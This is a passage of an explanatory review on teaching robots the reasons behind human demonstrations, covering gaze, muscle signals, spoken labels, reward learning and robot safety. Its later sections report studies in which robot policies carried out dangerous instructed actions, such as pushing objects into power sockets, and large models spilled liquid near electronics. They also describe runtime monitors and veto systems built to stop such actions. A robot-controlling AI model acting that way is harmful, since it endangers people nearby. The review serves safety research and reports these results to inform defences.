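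The experts in Ego-EXTRA had access only to the trainee's view and the conversation, so they couldn't feel or smell anything the camera missed. A model that learns from the videos and transcripts should therefore have nearly everything that led the experts to speak, apart from their own knowledge. The same restriction limits what they can teach, since they couldn't feel whether a bolt was tight. The hands in the footage also belong to beginners, so a robot that copied the movements would learn a beginner's technique instead of an expert's.

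Ragusa and colleagues turned the conversations into more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the expert's answer and four wrong ones. The best video model they tested chose the expert's answer 33 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. People answered about 90 per cent of a sample of 217 questions correctly. The models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Each model also saw only a few seconds of video before the question, although giving the best one 15 or 30 seconds lowered its score slightly. Adding the recent conversation raised its score to 36 per cent.

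The rule about dangerous actions is the most valuable part of this design for learning when to stop. Whenever an expert interrupts, the recording contains the situation, the action the trainee was about to take, and the expert's objection to it. Ordinary footage rarely has all three. But the trainees were cooking and repairing bicycles, tasks in which an expert in another room can usually speak up in time. It would be irresponsible to collect such recordings of electrical work by letting a beginner reach for a live wire.

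## Which added signals and lessons help a robot learn the reasons?

Sensors can record some of what guides an expert during the work, without interrupting to ask questions or relying on the expert's memory in a later interview. An eye tracker can show that an electrician looked at the meter before reaching for the wires, and electrodes on the forearm can show the muscles tightening before a lift. These measurements are proxy signals, which give evidence of intent but don't measure it directly. Teachers can also make each lesson more informative by naming the objects that matter, answering the robot's questions, or taking over when it makes a mistake.

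### Why the eyes and muscles act early

People see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so to guide a hand accurately they usually look at its target first. *In What Ways Do Eye Movements Contribute to Everyday Activities?* (Land and Hayhoe, 2001) compared people making tea with people making sandwiches. In both tasks, the eyes usually reached the next object before the hands began to act on it, and often moved on before the hands had finished. In tea-making, the eyes were about half a second ahead. People also sometimes looked to check that a condition had been met before they ended an action, much as an electrician glances at a meter.

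In *Eye–Hand Coordination in Object Manipulation* (2001), Johansson, Westling and colleagues had people pick up a bar and press a switch with it, sometimes with an obstacle in the way. People looked at where they were about to grip the bar, then at the switch, but never at their hand or the moving bar. Some also looked at the obstacle, so gaze can contain evidence of a constraint as well as a goal.

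Muscles have to act early because touch is too slow. By the time someone feels a heavy object slipping and tightens their grip, it may already have fallen. In 1988, Johansson and Westling had people lift an object whose weight changed between trials without any visible sign. Before each lift, people built up the force that had suited the previous weight, so the early force reflected the weight they expected, whether or not they were right. If the object was now lighter, it shot up too high, and if it was heavier, it stayed on the table until they pulled harder.

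In a second experiment from the same year, people held a container while a ball fell into it. They tightened their grip before the ball landed if they had dropped it themselves, but only afterwards if someone else had dropped it without warning. An ordinary video would hardly show this difference in timing.

### A dataset built around bodily signals

Those experiments took place in laboratories or involved only a few people. HumanCOIN, the dataset from Wu, Liu and colleagues, contains similar signals on a much larger scale. Its 12,500 hours of first-person video come from 38 kinds of place, including kitchens, offices and factory workshops. All of the video has gaze data, although most of that data is estimated. For 2,000 of those hours, people also wore armbands that measured muscle activity through eight electrodes on each forearm. For another 500 hours, they wore the armbands and a cap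 that recorded brain activity through the scalp.

The muscle recordings include tasks with heavy objects that the collectors weighed, so researchers can check whether muscle activity before a lift matches the object's weight, although the armbands don't measure grip force directly. The brain recordings may contain two useful signals. Brain activity builds up slowly for hundreds of milliseconds before a voluntary movement, and a distinct response follows very soon after a mistake. That response could mark moments when a worker realised something was wrong, even if they carried on working.

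Movement disturbs brain recordings, so for about 350 of the 500 hours, people worked at a fixed desk and kept their heads as still as they could. They first saw a blue screen and imagined doing the task, then saw a green screen and did it. This gives researchers a recording of the plan without movement, but the conditions are very different from an electrician's ordinary workday.

Wu, Liu and colleagues state plainly that their premise is untested. They have not shown that these signals add anything to the video, and they trained no robot policy on them. They propose comparing two probabilities:

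p(a|o,m) and p(a|o)

As before, a is the action and o is the observation, while m stands for the recorded signals. A researcher could train one policy with m and another without it, then compare how well each predicts actions in new recordings.

Suppose 100 recordings show people reaching for identical mugs with lids, half of them full and half empty. The images just before each lift look the same, so a policy given only the images can do no better than assign a 0.5 probability to a firm lift. If muscle activity shows which weight the person expected in 90 of the 100 cases, a policy that is also given this signal can predict the right lift 90 per cent of the time. If the two policies predict equally well, the added signals are redundant. Wu, Liu and colleagues accept that this could happen, since people's gaze may be predictable from the scene and brain activity may follow the movement.

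A positive result also might not show that muscle signals reveal a person's intent. Muscles move the hand, so their activity a few hundredths of a second earlier will help predict the hand's movement whatever the person is thinking. A convincing test would use signals from well before the movement. The recordings of people imagining a task would be better still, because they contain no movement that could explain the result.

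### Estimated gaze can't add what the video lacks

Most of HumanCOIN's gaze data can't pass this test even in principle. In the 10,000-hour part, nobody wore an eye tracker. Software looked at the head-camera video and estimated where the wearer was looking. The estimate is therefore a function of the video, m = f(o), and a policy that already has the same video learns nothing new about that person from it:

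p(a|o,f(o)) = p(a|o)

If an electrician looked at a scorch mark but the software estimated that they looked at a screw, the dataset records the screw. The estimate can still be useful for training, because the software learned from other recordings how people tend to look at things. But it adds no information about what this electrician noticed beyond what is already in the video.

The estimates may even make the test misleading. The software processes two seconds of video at a time, so an estimate for the start of that period can depend on frames from the end. If a researcher gives a policy this estimate along with video only up to the present, the policy may predict the next action better because the estimate contains information about what the hand did next.

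HumanCOIN includes directly measured gaze only for the roughly 350 hours recorded at a desk. By contrast, Wu, Liu and colleagues note that Ego-Exo4D, the collection with expert commentary, includes gaze in 99 per cent of its recordings.

The robot has no forearm muscles, scalp or human eyes to record, so it has to work without these signals. One option is to train a network to predict them from the robot's camera, which has the same limits as estimated gaze. Another is to use the signals only during training, to influence what the policy learns from the images.

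### Training a policy to look where people looked

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses gaze to reduce causal confusion, based on the idea that experts mostly look at things that affect their decisions. In the brake-light example, the driver looks at the pedestrian, not the light on the dashboard.

The software first turns the gaze recordings into a mask, a copy of the image that is bright where the expert looked and dark elsewhere. The mask includes looks from nearby moments, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things they are about to need. In the Atari test games, a look one frame away counted 0.7 times as much as a current one, and a look two frames away counted 0.7², or 0.49, times as much. The software can use later looks because training happens after the recording is finished.

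It then measures how strongly the policy's visual network responds to each part of the image. Training minimises

L = L_BC + λ × (average squared difference between the response and the mask)

L_BC is the usual behavioural cloning loss, and λ sets the weight given to the gaze data. Training penalises a network for responding strongly to the dashboard light, even when the light perfectly predicts the driver's action. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

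The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They tested each method on the ordinary games and on versions that displayed the player's previous action on the screen, the misleading clue that de Haan and colleagues had used. GABRIL scored an average of 13.0 per cent more than behavioural cloning on the ordinary games and 27.1 per cent more on the misleading ones. (The paper's headline figure of 179 per cent compares the size of GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods, so it doesn't mean that scores nearly tripled.)

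Gaze seems to matter most when there is a misleading clue to ignore. An earlier method called OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze, also gained 13.0 per cent on the ordinary games but only 11.3 per cent on the misleading ones.

But gaze didn't eliminate the confusion. In the game DemonAttack, displaying the previous action reduced behavioural cloning's score from 734 to 263. GABRIL raised it to 437, still well below 734. The results also varied between games, and in RoadRunner GABRIL did slightly worse than cloning whether or not the previous action was displayed.

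In a driving simulator, training with GABRIL on 71 minutes of demonstrations with gaze data improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on new ones. The researchers trained only one model per method for this test, so small differences between methods mean little. They haven't tested GABRIL on a physical robot.

The researchers say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats what the expert did a moment ago. They also expect gaze to be harder to record accurately when someone is moving around a real workplace than when they are sitting at a monitor. But collectors may not need to record gaze for every demonstration. In two of the games, the policy still did reasonably well when only a fifth had gaze data.

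In the electrician's case, this kind of training would probably make a policy respond more to the digits on the meter, which would be useful because they occupy so little of the image. But if the meter always read zero during training, the policy could respond strongly to the digits and still not learn what to do when they read 230 volts.

### What gaze reveals about skill

Gaze may also help engineers decide whom a robot should copy. In *SkillSight*, Wu, Ashutosh and Grauman (2025) trained models to judge people's skill from first-person recordings of sport, dance, music and cooking in Ego-Exo4D. There were four skill levels, from novice to late expert. A model that used video and measured gaze chose the right level 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for the best model using video alone and 32.3 per cent for always choosing the most common level.

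They also trained a model that needs no video after training. It reached 44.4 per cent, nearly matching the best video model, while using about 1/73 of the power. Glasses could therefore collect this kind of signal for a long time on a small battery.

Some differences in where experts and novices look are easy to interpret. Novice pianists looked at their hands 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for experts, who spent more time looking at the sheet music. Skilled climbers looked further up the wall. A robot's trainers could use such patterns to find out what experts check that beginners miss.

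The "gaze-only" model in *SkillSight* also received head movements, so its headline result is weaker evidence for the role of gaze itself than it seems. The paper's supplement reports 41.4 per cent accuracy with gaze direction alone and 41.8 per cent with head movement alone. Software can already estimate head movement from ordinary head-camera footage, so an eye tracker adds something, but less than the headline result suggests.

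The results were disappointing for cooking, the activity closest to the jobs that companies want robots to do. The model with video and gaze scored 58.5 per cent, the same as the best model with video alone. The model without video scored 47.2 per cent, slightly worse than always guessing the most common level. Wu, Ashutosh and Grauman show a failure in which someone is slicing vegetables, where the skill lies in small hand movements, as it does in a lot of manual work.

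No robot learned anything in these experiments. An engineer could use skill ratings to give experts' recordings more weight in training, but a robot couldn't learn from a rating what the expert was trying to achieve or avoid.

### Marking and naming what matters

A teacher can tell the robot what to pay attention to. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this with stickers and speech. In their example, a robot has to learn to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, the robot may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl instead of the cup.

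A little arithmetic shows why more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Suppose the bowl is always 10 centimetres to the left of the cup. If c is the cup's position and b is the bowl's, then c = b + 10 in every recording. The rule "reach for c" fits perfectly, but so does any mixture:

target = w × c + (1 − w) × (b + 10)

With w = 1 the robot uses only the cup, and with w = 0 it uses only the bowl. If somebody moves the bowl 20 centimetres further left and leaves the cup in place, a robot with w = 0.5 reaches 10 centimetres to the left of the cup. Dai and colleagues prove the general version of this result for policies that are linear functions of what the robot observes.

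With CIVIL, the lesson goes like this:

1. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, such as the cup and the coffee machine. The robot's camera can work out each marker's position.
2. The teacher steers the robot through the task with a joystick and talks at the same time, for example saying "pick up the cup".
3. Software transcribes the speech, finds the objects that the teacher named or marked, and blacks out the rest of each image.
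4. The policy learns to copy the actions from these masked images. Part of its internal description of the scene also has to match the markers' positions.
5. A further network learns to produce the same internal description from the full images, after software has painted out the markers. The robot can then work without markers or speech.

In a simulated test, the robot learned to pick up a block that was always on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while each of the other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. In another task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and slide a door if it was off. With 40 demonstrations, CIVIL did better than the other methods, although ordinary behavioural cloning also did well. The task resembles an electrician acting on a meter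 reading, except that the demonstrations included both states of the light.

Naming and marking objects takes time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations. To test whether it is worth that time, Dai and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had five minutes to teach with markers and speech, and five minutes with demonstrations alone. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, and eleven without.

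The researchers then trained each kind of policy on seven minutes of data from several people. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in more than 77 per cent of trials, compared with about 40 per cent for behavioural cloning. The test used only nine arrangements of objects, repeated with three trained versions of each policy. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might find it harder to choose what to mark.

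This method teaches the robot which objects the action depended on. Dai and colleagues describe that as teaching the robot why the person acted. The objects are part of the reason, and are enough to distinguish the cup from the bowl, but they don't explain why the teacher held the cup by its side or what they would have done if it had been cracked. The method also relies on the teacher to remember everything relevant. An electrician who no longer notices that they look for scorch marks probably won't put a marker on one.

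Speech contains more than the names of objects. If the teacher says "place it carefully under the machine", the software uses the words to find the machine but ignores "carefully". Dai and colleagues suggest that future systems also use descriptions like this.

### Using a sentence to narrow the reward

Language can also help narrow down the many rewards that could explain the same behaviour. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug across a table. A person guides it along a curved path that passes far from a laptop and close to a human. They may want to protect the laptop, bring the mug near the human, or follow a curved path. If they add "stay away from the laptop", most of these explanations become unlikely.

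Masked IRL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In its tests, 19 numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop, the table and the human. A large language model reads the instruction and marks which of the numbers matter. The software then changes each of the others at random and penalises the learned reward if it changes too. Leaving out some averaging, the penalty is

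Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the reward in situation s, and mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. If the instruction concerns only the laptop, moving the human shouldn't affect the reward. If the reward rises from 5 to 7 when the human moves, the penalty is 2.

The language model sometimes marks the wrong numbers, so Hwang and colleagues penalize unmarked numbers instead of deleting them. Strong evidence from the demonstrations can then still outweigh a mistake. When they deleted numbers based on the language model's choices, the method did poorly.

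People also give vague instructions, such as "stay away" without saying from what. The language model then compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person took a detour around the laptop, they probably meant the laptop. In tests with six preferences, the model's suggestions included the correct meaning 76 per cent of the time.

Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with an earlier method that also received the instructions but had no such penalty. They measured how often the learned reward gave the better of two paths the higher score. Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

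Another test used 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by moving a real robot's arm. The system used the learned reward to pick a path from a recorded set. When the language model chose what mattered, the gap between the chosen path and the best one was 45 per cent smaller than with the earlier method. This shows that the learned reward was better, but the robot didn't have to plan a new movement or complete a task.

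This method comes closer than the others here to teaching a constraint. A sentence can state something that no demonstration showed, and the learned reward worked for some preferences that weren't in its training data. But the reward can depend only on the numbers used to describe the scene. "Don't touch the wires if there is a voltage" wouldn't help a system whose scene description includes the positions of the wires and the meter but not the meter's reading.

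### Letting the robot ask

Teachers don't always know what the robot has failed to understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that lets a robot find a likely gap in the demonstrations and ask about it. The robot carries a cup past a laptop. In the demonstrations, the cup is always upright, but its distance from the laptop varies widely. The teacher may not care about the distance, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it.

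The mathematics shows why watching can't settle this. They assume that the probability of a path τ is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

For each feature i, such as distance from the laptop, φᵢ is its value for the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. β and θ affect the path only through their product, so someone who cares a lot but pays no attention (θ = 5, β = 0) behaves the same as someone who pays full attention but doesn't care (θ = 0, β = 1).

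The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model helps exclude features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. Training treats the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else.

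Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before they gave three more demonstrations, the robot did one of three things, depending on the condition: it named the feature, showed them what it had learned so far, or only asked for more demonstrations. Naming the feature improved the result by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst path and the best. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.016 and 0.018.

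The gain is small, but watching the robot's mistakes didn't help people correct them. The researchers had told everyone at the start which four things mattered, so the robot's question worked by directing their attention. They also made sure that the robot always asked about the right feature. They tested whether it could find that feature itself only in simulation, not with real people's demonstrations.

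This method assumes that the person was carefully controlling any feature that hardly varies, which is a problem for skilled work. In the electricians' recordings, the meter reads zero every time, so the robot would probably treat the reading as fully learned and ask about something else.

### Correcting the robot as it works

A person can also wait until the robot does something wrong and then correct it. Like DAgger, this covers situations the robot gets itself into, but it also records when the person decided the robot should act differently.

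The correction can be a push. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push on the robot's arm as evidence of what the person wants. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path after the push, then adjusts its reward:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Suppose the robot planned to carry a mug 40 centimetres above a table and the person pushes it down to 25. The height changes by −15, so the weight on height falls by 15α, where α sets how fast the robot learns. The robot now gets less reward for height, so it stays lower for the rest of the task. Without this update, the arm would give way to the push and then return to its old path.

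But a push can be ambiguous. Someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it by accident, and the robot may conclude that they want it tilted. Merker and colleagues point out that people often can't separate the signals for different features.

Words can make a correction clearer. LILAC, a 2023 system by Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, lets an operator correct a moving robot with phrases like "to the right," and the robot adapts immediately. But Hwang and colleagues note that such systems assume the instructions are clear.

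The operator can also take full control, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments with plugs and sockets. Those corrections produced a larger gain than most of the methods above have shown on a physical robot, but the robot learned only a better movement for each situation. When an operator takes over because a plug is off-centre, the data include the plug's position and the operator's movement but not the operator's reason for the movement. A short spoken explanation at that moment, such as "it's too far left", would take little effort and could be combined with a method like Masked IRL.

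### What each method supplies and costs

| Method | Part of intent it supplies | Extra cost | Evidence that behaviour improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gaze, Banayeeanzade and colleagues | What the expert was attending to | An eye tracker, but no extra time per demonstration | 13 to 27% higher game scores and about 8% better simulated driving |
| Muscle and brain signals, Wu, Liu and colleagues | Expected weight, preparation, perhaps noticing an error | Electrodes, trained wearers and 15 minutes' rest per hour | None yet |
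| Markers and speech, Dai and colleagues | Which objects the action depends on | Nine demonstrations in five minutes instead of eleven | Over 77% success on a real robot, against about 40% |
| Instructions, Hwang and colleagues | Preferences and simple constraints | About a sentence per demonstration | Better choices among recorded paths |
| Robot's questions, Merker and colleagues | How to treat a neglected feature | Three more demonstrations per question | A small gain with 12 people |
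| Taking over, Guo and colleagues | When to change course, and how | Two hours of supervision for one task | 10 to 53% success on a real robot |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and measures differ so much. The people in these experiments played games at a monitor, steered a robot with a joystick or moved its arm by hand, so none of the improvements came from ordinary first-person video of skilled workers.

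Gaze and speech would be the easiest signals to add to that kind of video. Some camera glasses already track the wearer's eyes, and most cameras have a microphone. A worker who names things while working would give the software much of the information that CIVIL's teachers provide, although talking may slow the work down. Collectors would also have to keep the sound, which HubEgo-100K leaves out.

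Making better use of the expert's words would matter even more. An electrician might say, "I'm checking the meter, and if it shows anything I'll stop." CIVIL's software would find the meter in the image and keep it visible to the policy, but would discard the condition for stopping.

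## Can a robot learn safety judgments from work that went well?

Safety knowledge is harder to film than the rest of a job because it appears mainly in rare events, decisions to stop and actions that workers avoid. Recordings of work that went well contain few of these. For example, an electrician who says "if it shows anything I'll stop" may never have to stop on camera.

A large collection can also miss a hazard that a robot is almost certain to meet. Suppose 1,000 recordings include no live circuit. The true rate of live circuits could still be 3 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 dead circuits in a row is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A robot that did 10,000 jobs at that rate would meet about 30 live circuits, with no example of one in its training recordings.

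The people who prepare training data often add to the shortage of failure examples. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, finds that most strongly favour successful demonstrations, and that collectors frequently discard failures and near-failures or label them only roughly.

### What safe demonstrations teach

Safe demonstrations teach some kinds of caution. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a motion planner to generate 19,664 simulated demonstrations in which the robot never hit anything, then trained eight VLAs on them. One of these, π0.5, learned to steer around obstacles on a table. When the researchers removed the obstacles, it moved straight to its target instead of repeating the detour, so it had connected the detour with the obstacles.

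The demonstrations could teach the arm to avoid obstacles because each obstacle changed its path. But in a harder test, where the arm had to avoid unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, ten times as many demonstrations reduced collisions only from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent of trials. The planner, which knew the exact position of everything, had no collisions.

Safe demonstrations can make a robot more dangerous when similar movements are safe in one situation and hazardous in another. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need much the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four VLAs on the safe tasks alone. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

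The same thing happened on a real robot arm controlled by π0. It completed 46.0 per cent of safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of dangerous ones, averaged over five groups of tasks with 100 trials of each instruction. In the group where the robot handed something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89 per cent of the safe handovers and 82 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Even when the robot failed at a dangerous task, it had usually tried to do it. In simulation, π0 reached the point just before an object would enter the power socket in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 78 per cent for the harmless slot. After that, it often failed because it was clumsy. Its compliance is hardly surprising, since the instructions asked for the dangerous action and nobody had trained these policies to refuse. But the policies still hadn't learned when to avoid a movement they had learned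 to make.

### Unsafe work that ends well

A job can succeed even though someone took a serious risk. Suppose that in 300 of the 1,000 recordings, the electrician turns off a switch and grips the wires without testing them. Every circuit happens to be dead, so all 1,000 jobs end with a working socket and no injury. A label that records only success can't show which electricians tested the wires. A policy that reproduces the recordings will skip the test 30 per cent of the time. If 30 of 10,000 later jobs involve a live circuit, the robot will grip the wires without testing in about nine of them, even if it responds perfectly whenever it does test.

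The shortcut also saves time, so a company that selected the fastest successful recordings would probably collect more examples of it. Someone who knows the trade would have to check the method as well as the result.

Robots' own successes have the same problem. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects to 66 simulated scenarios. They recorded whether the robot finished the task and, separately, whether it broke a safety limit on the way. Among the four policies with complete results, the best broke a limit in 12.5 per cent of its successful runs and the worst in 37.5 per cent. An engineer who used every successful run for further training would include the runs that broke a limit as good examples.

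In these tests, the more capable policies were also safer, which seems to contradict HazardArena. The results probably differ because the hazards do. Better control helps a robot lift a pot without brushing against something hot, but it helps just as much with pushing an object into a power socket. More skill should therefore reduce accidental burns and collisions, but it won't make a robot decline to touch a live wire.

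### Learning from mistakes and refusals

Some datasets deliberately record mistakes. In *HoloAssist* (2023), an instructor watches a live first-person view of someone doing a task and corrects them as they work. According to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, the collection has 166 hours from 350 pairs of people, with labels for the mistakes and the types of intervention. *Technical Report for Egocentric Mistake Detection for the HoloAssist Challenge* (2025) quotes one of the written error descriptions, "The battery is upside down", a mistake that poses little danger. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) describes IndustReal, which has 84 videos of people assembling a toy car and marks steps that were missed or done wrongly.

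*IndEgo* (2025) comes closer to workplace safety. Its 25 industrial tasks include planned mistakes, such as skipping a safety step or using the wrong tool, and accidental ones, some caused by fatigue. One of its four mistake categories covers those that can cause harm. These labels could help engineers find and remove unsafe habits before training a robot.

Software can't yet do this reliably by itself. In IndEgo's tests, current models fell far short of reliable detection. Part of the difficulty is that an action can look correct on its own but be wrong at that point in the job, as *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) points out. For example, gripping a wire is an ordinary step, but it is dangerous if the worker hasn't yet gotten a zero reading.

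Robots can also learn from their own failures. *FailSafe* (2025) describes software that creates failures in a simulator, finds actions that recover from them, and checks each recovery before adding it to the training data. The data train a vision-language model that helps a VLA recover. *Failing Forward* (2026) describes a policy that learns from successful and failed runs, and uses the failed runs to steer its actions away from similar failures. This improved success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. These methods suit failures that a robot can safely repeat, such as a missed grasp, but not dangerous ones, such as gripping a live wire.

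For serious hazards, a robot can practise stopping instead. Chen, Gao and colleagues generated recordings in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to approach, and returns to its resting position before it does any harm. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. This reduced the share of dangerous tasks that the real robot completed from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4 per cent. In simulation, π0 reached the last point before harm in 6 per cent of dangerous tasks, down from 61 per cent.

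This is strong evidence that a robot can learn to stop from examples of stopping, and that the examples needn't put anyone at risk. But the examples of refusal came from the same kind of paired tasks as the tests, so the result doesn't show how the robot would respond to a hazard not included in those tasks. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked nearly alike. Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly learned to recognise surface patterns.

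The electrician's two cases look more alike than most of these pairs because only a few digits on the display differ. A company could film such pairs with a rigged meter, but it would also need to show the electrician switching off the supply and testing again after stopping. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* recommends that labels for failures include what led up to them, their cause, the recovery and its result, which would cover this sequence.

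### Do general models already know the hazards?

A robot may not need to learn about hazards from video. General models are trained on a great deal of text, including safety manuals and accident reports, so they can very likely identify touching a live wire as dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based partly on hospital records of real injuries. Models had to name the most likely injury in a written scene, such as a child with a grandparent's pill in his mouth. Three leading models of the time averaged 92.3 per cent.

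The scores fell as the questions got closer to action. When asked how a proposed action would affect the risk, the best models were right 74 per cent of the time. In another test, models received a computer-generated image and a rule, such as a weight limit for a robot's arms, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They did worst on rules about what a particular gripper can hold, a subject people rarely write about.

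Recognising a hazard is also different from avoiding it while moving. The next table gives scores for each, though only two of the four benchmarks, LIBERO-Safety and HazardArena, tested both. The last row is for RoboRisk, a test in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) of general models that control robot arms directly.

| Source | Recognising hazards | Behaviour in action |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | Named 92% of likely injuries from text | Not tested on a moving robot |
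| Cui, Zhang and colleagues | Refused 56–80% of openly malicious requests and 20–36% of subtly dangerous ones | π0.5 had collisions in 10% of trials in a hard avoidance test |
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | A vision-language model caught 77% of dangerous tasks on average, and all the electrical ones | π0 completed 40% of dangerous tasks on a real robot |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not tested separately | Six models caused or risked harm in 9–77% of runs |

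The two columns mostly cover different models and hazards, so the gap between them is only approximate. But it appears even with very capable models. In RoboRisk, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Both models would very likely answer a written question about these hazards correctly. The models generally did badly at planning around hazards that the instruction didn't mention, and the electrician's instruction doesn't mention any either.

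Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that training a VLA on actions may suppress or bypass the safety knowledge in its vision-language model. They haven't shown this directly, but it would fit the earlier finding that π0.5 can represent where an object is and still send the arm somewhere else.

The optimists are largely right that general models know the common hazards, and this fills some of the gap in the video. But a robot can have this knowledge in its software and still not use it when it acts. Extra training on a small number of examples can help. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 pairs of images and rules, with worked reasoning for each. Afterwards, it broke the rules less often than any of the leading models they tested, though it was only pointing at objects in pictures.

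### Safety outside the policy

Engineers don't have to rely on what a policy has learned. They can let it propose movements and have something else check them.

Most robot safety has traditionally relied on physical limits. A controller caps the arm's speed and force, keeps it inside a permitted area, and stops it if it is about to hit something. International standards such as ISO 10218-1 and ISO/TS 15066 cover these limits. The limits work even if the policy is badly wrong, because they don't depend on how the policy chooses actions. But they also don't account for what objects are for, so an arm that moves slowly and gently and hits nothing can still put a phone in water. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) therefore distinguishes these limits from "semantic action safety", which covers the everyday dangers of an open environment.

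A runtime monitor checks measurements throughout the task. Lyu and colleagues use monitors to score simulated runs, but a robot could use the same calculation to stop itself. Each monitor calculates a margin:

q = permitted value − measured value

If q is below zero, the robot has broken the limit. If q is positive but less than the warning margin, the monitor gives a warning. With a force limit of 20 newtons and a warning margin of 5, a force of 17 newtons gives q = 20 − 17 = 3, which is a warning, and a force of 22 newtons gives q = −2, which is a violation. Other monitors track the order of steps so that a robot can't, for example, insert something before opening the container. A collision monitor also has to predict collisions. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) point out in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* that it must distinguish a robot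 that is safely clear of a person from one that is about to make contact.

Rules can also be written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that in 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into robots because the laws were in English. A language model can now read such a rule and apply it to a planned action. The researchers also tested ways for software to amend written rules to improve the resulting judgments.

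A reasoning model can apply these rules by vetoing actions. LEASH, which Zhu and colleagues developed, does this at three points:

1. Before the robot starts, the software checks the instruction against the current camera images. It can end the task at this point.
2. Before each action, it checks what the robot is about to do. If it blocks the action, the model controlling the robot has to propose another.
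3. During a longer movement, it pauses the robot just before the gripper opens or pours something, and checks again.

Each check uses a fast model to assign a safety score between 0 and 1, and blocks anything that scores at or below a set threshold. The model that controls the robot receives the same written rules.

In 276 simulated runs per model, LEASH reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of actual or potential harm from 11.2 per cent to zero, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 18.5 to 1.4 per cent. Both models also completed slightly more tasks safely. The checks added about four seconds to an average run of four minutes. Gemini 4 Argon improved less, from 9.1 to 5.8 per cent, partly because it sometimes seemed not to follow the rules. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules and the checks separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

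With LEASH, four models each ran 13 times on a physical robot without causing harm. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a model that causes harm in 20 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 13. All four models failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. A robot this cautious around people will be safe but of limited use as an electrician's assistant.

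### Which layer would stop at 230 volts?

Suppose the policy has learned only the motions, and the meter now reads 230 volts. The policy proposes to grip the wires.

| Layer | What it must already know | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on force, speed and area | Where things are, and how fast and hard the arm may move | A gentle grip breaks no limit, so the robot takes the wires |
| Runtime monitor | The reading as a number, the permitted voltage, and which terminals the robot tested | The margin is far below zero, so the robot stops |
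| Written rule | That bare wires are safe to touch only after a zero reading | Nothing, unless a model or monitor applies it |
| Reasoning model with a veto | What the rule means and where to find the reading | The robot stops if the model reads the display correctly before the grip |

An engineer could extend the physical limits to keep the arm away from every terminal, but then it couldn't replace a socket even when the circuit was dead. The monitor is the most dependable choice here, because it could get the voltage directly from the meter, without a camera. But somebody has to foresee the hazard and build a monitor for it. An engineer who asked electricians about live circuits would know to build this one, but might not think to ask about damaged insulation or a wet wall.

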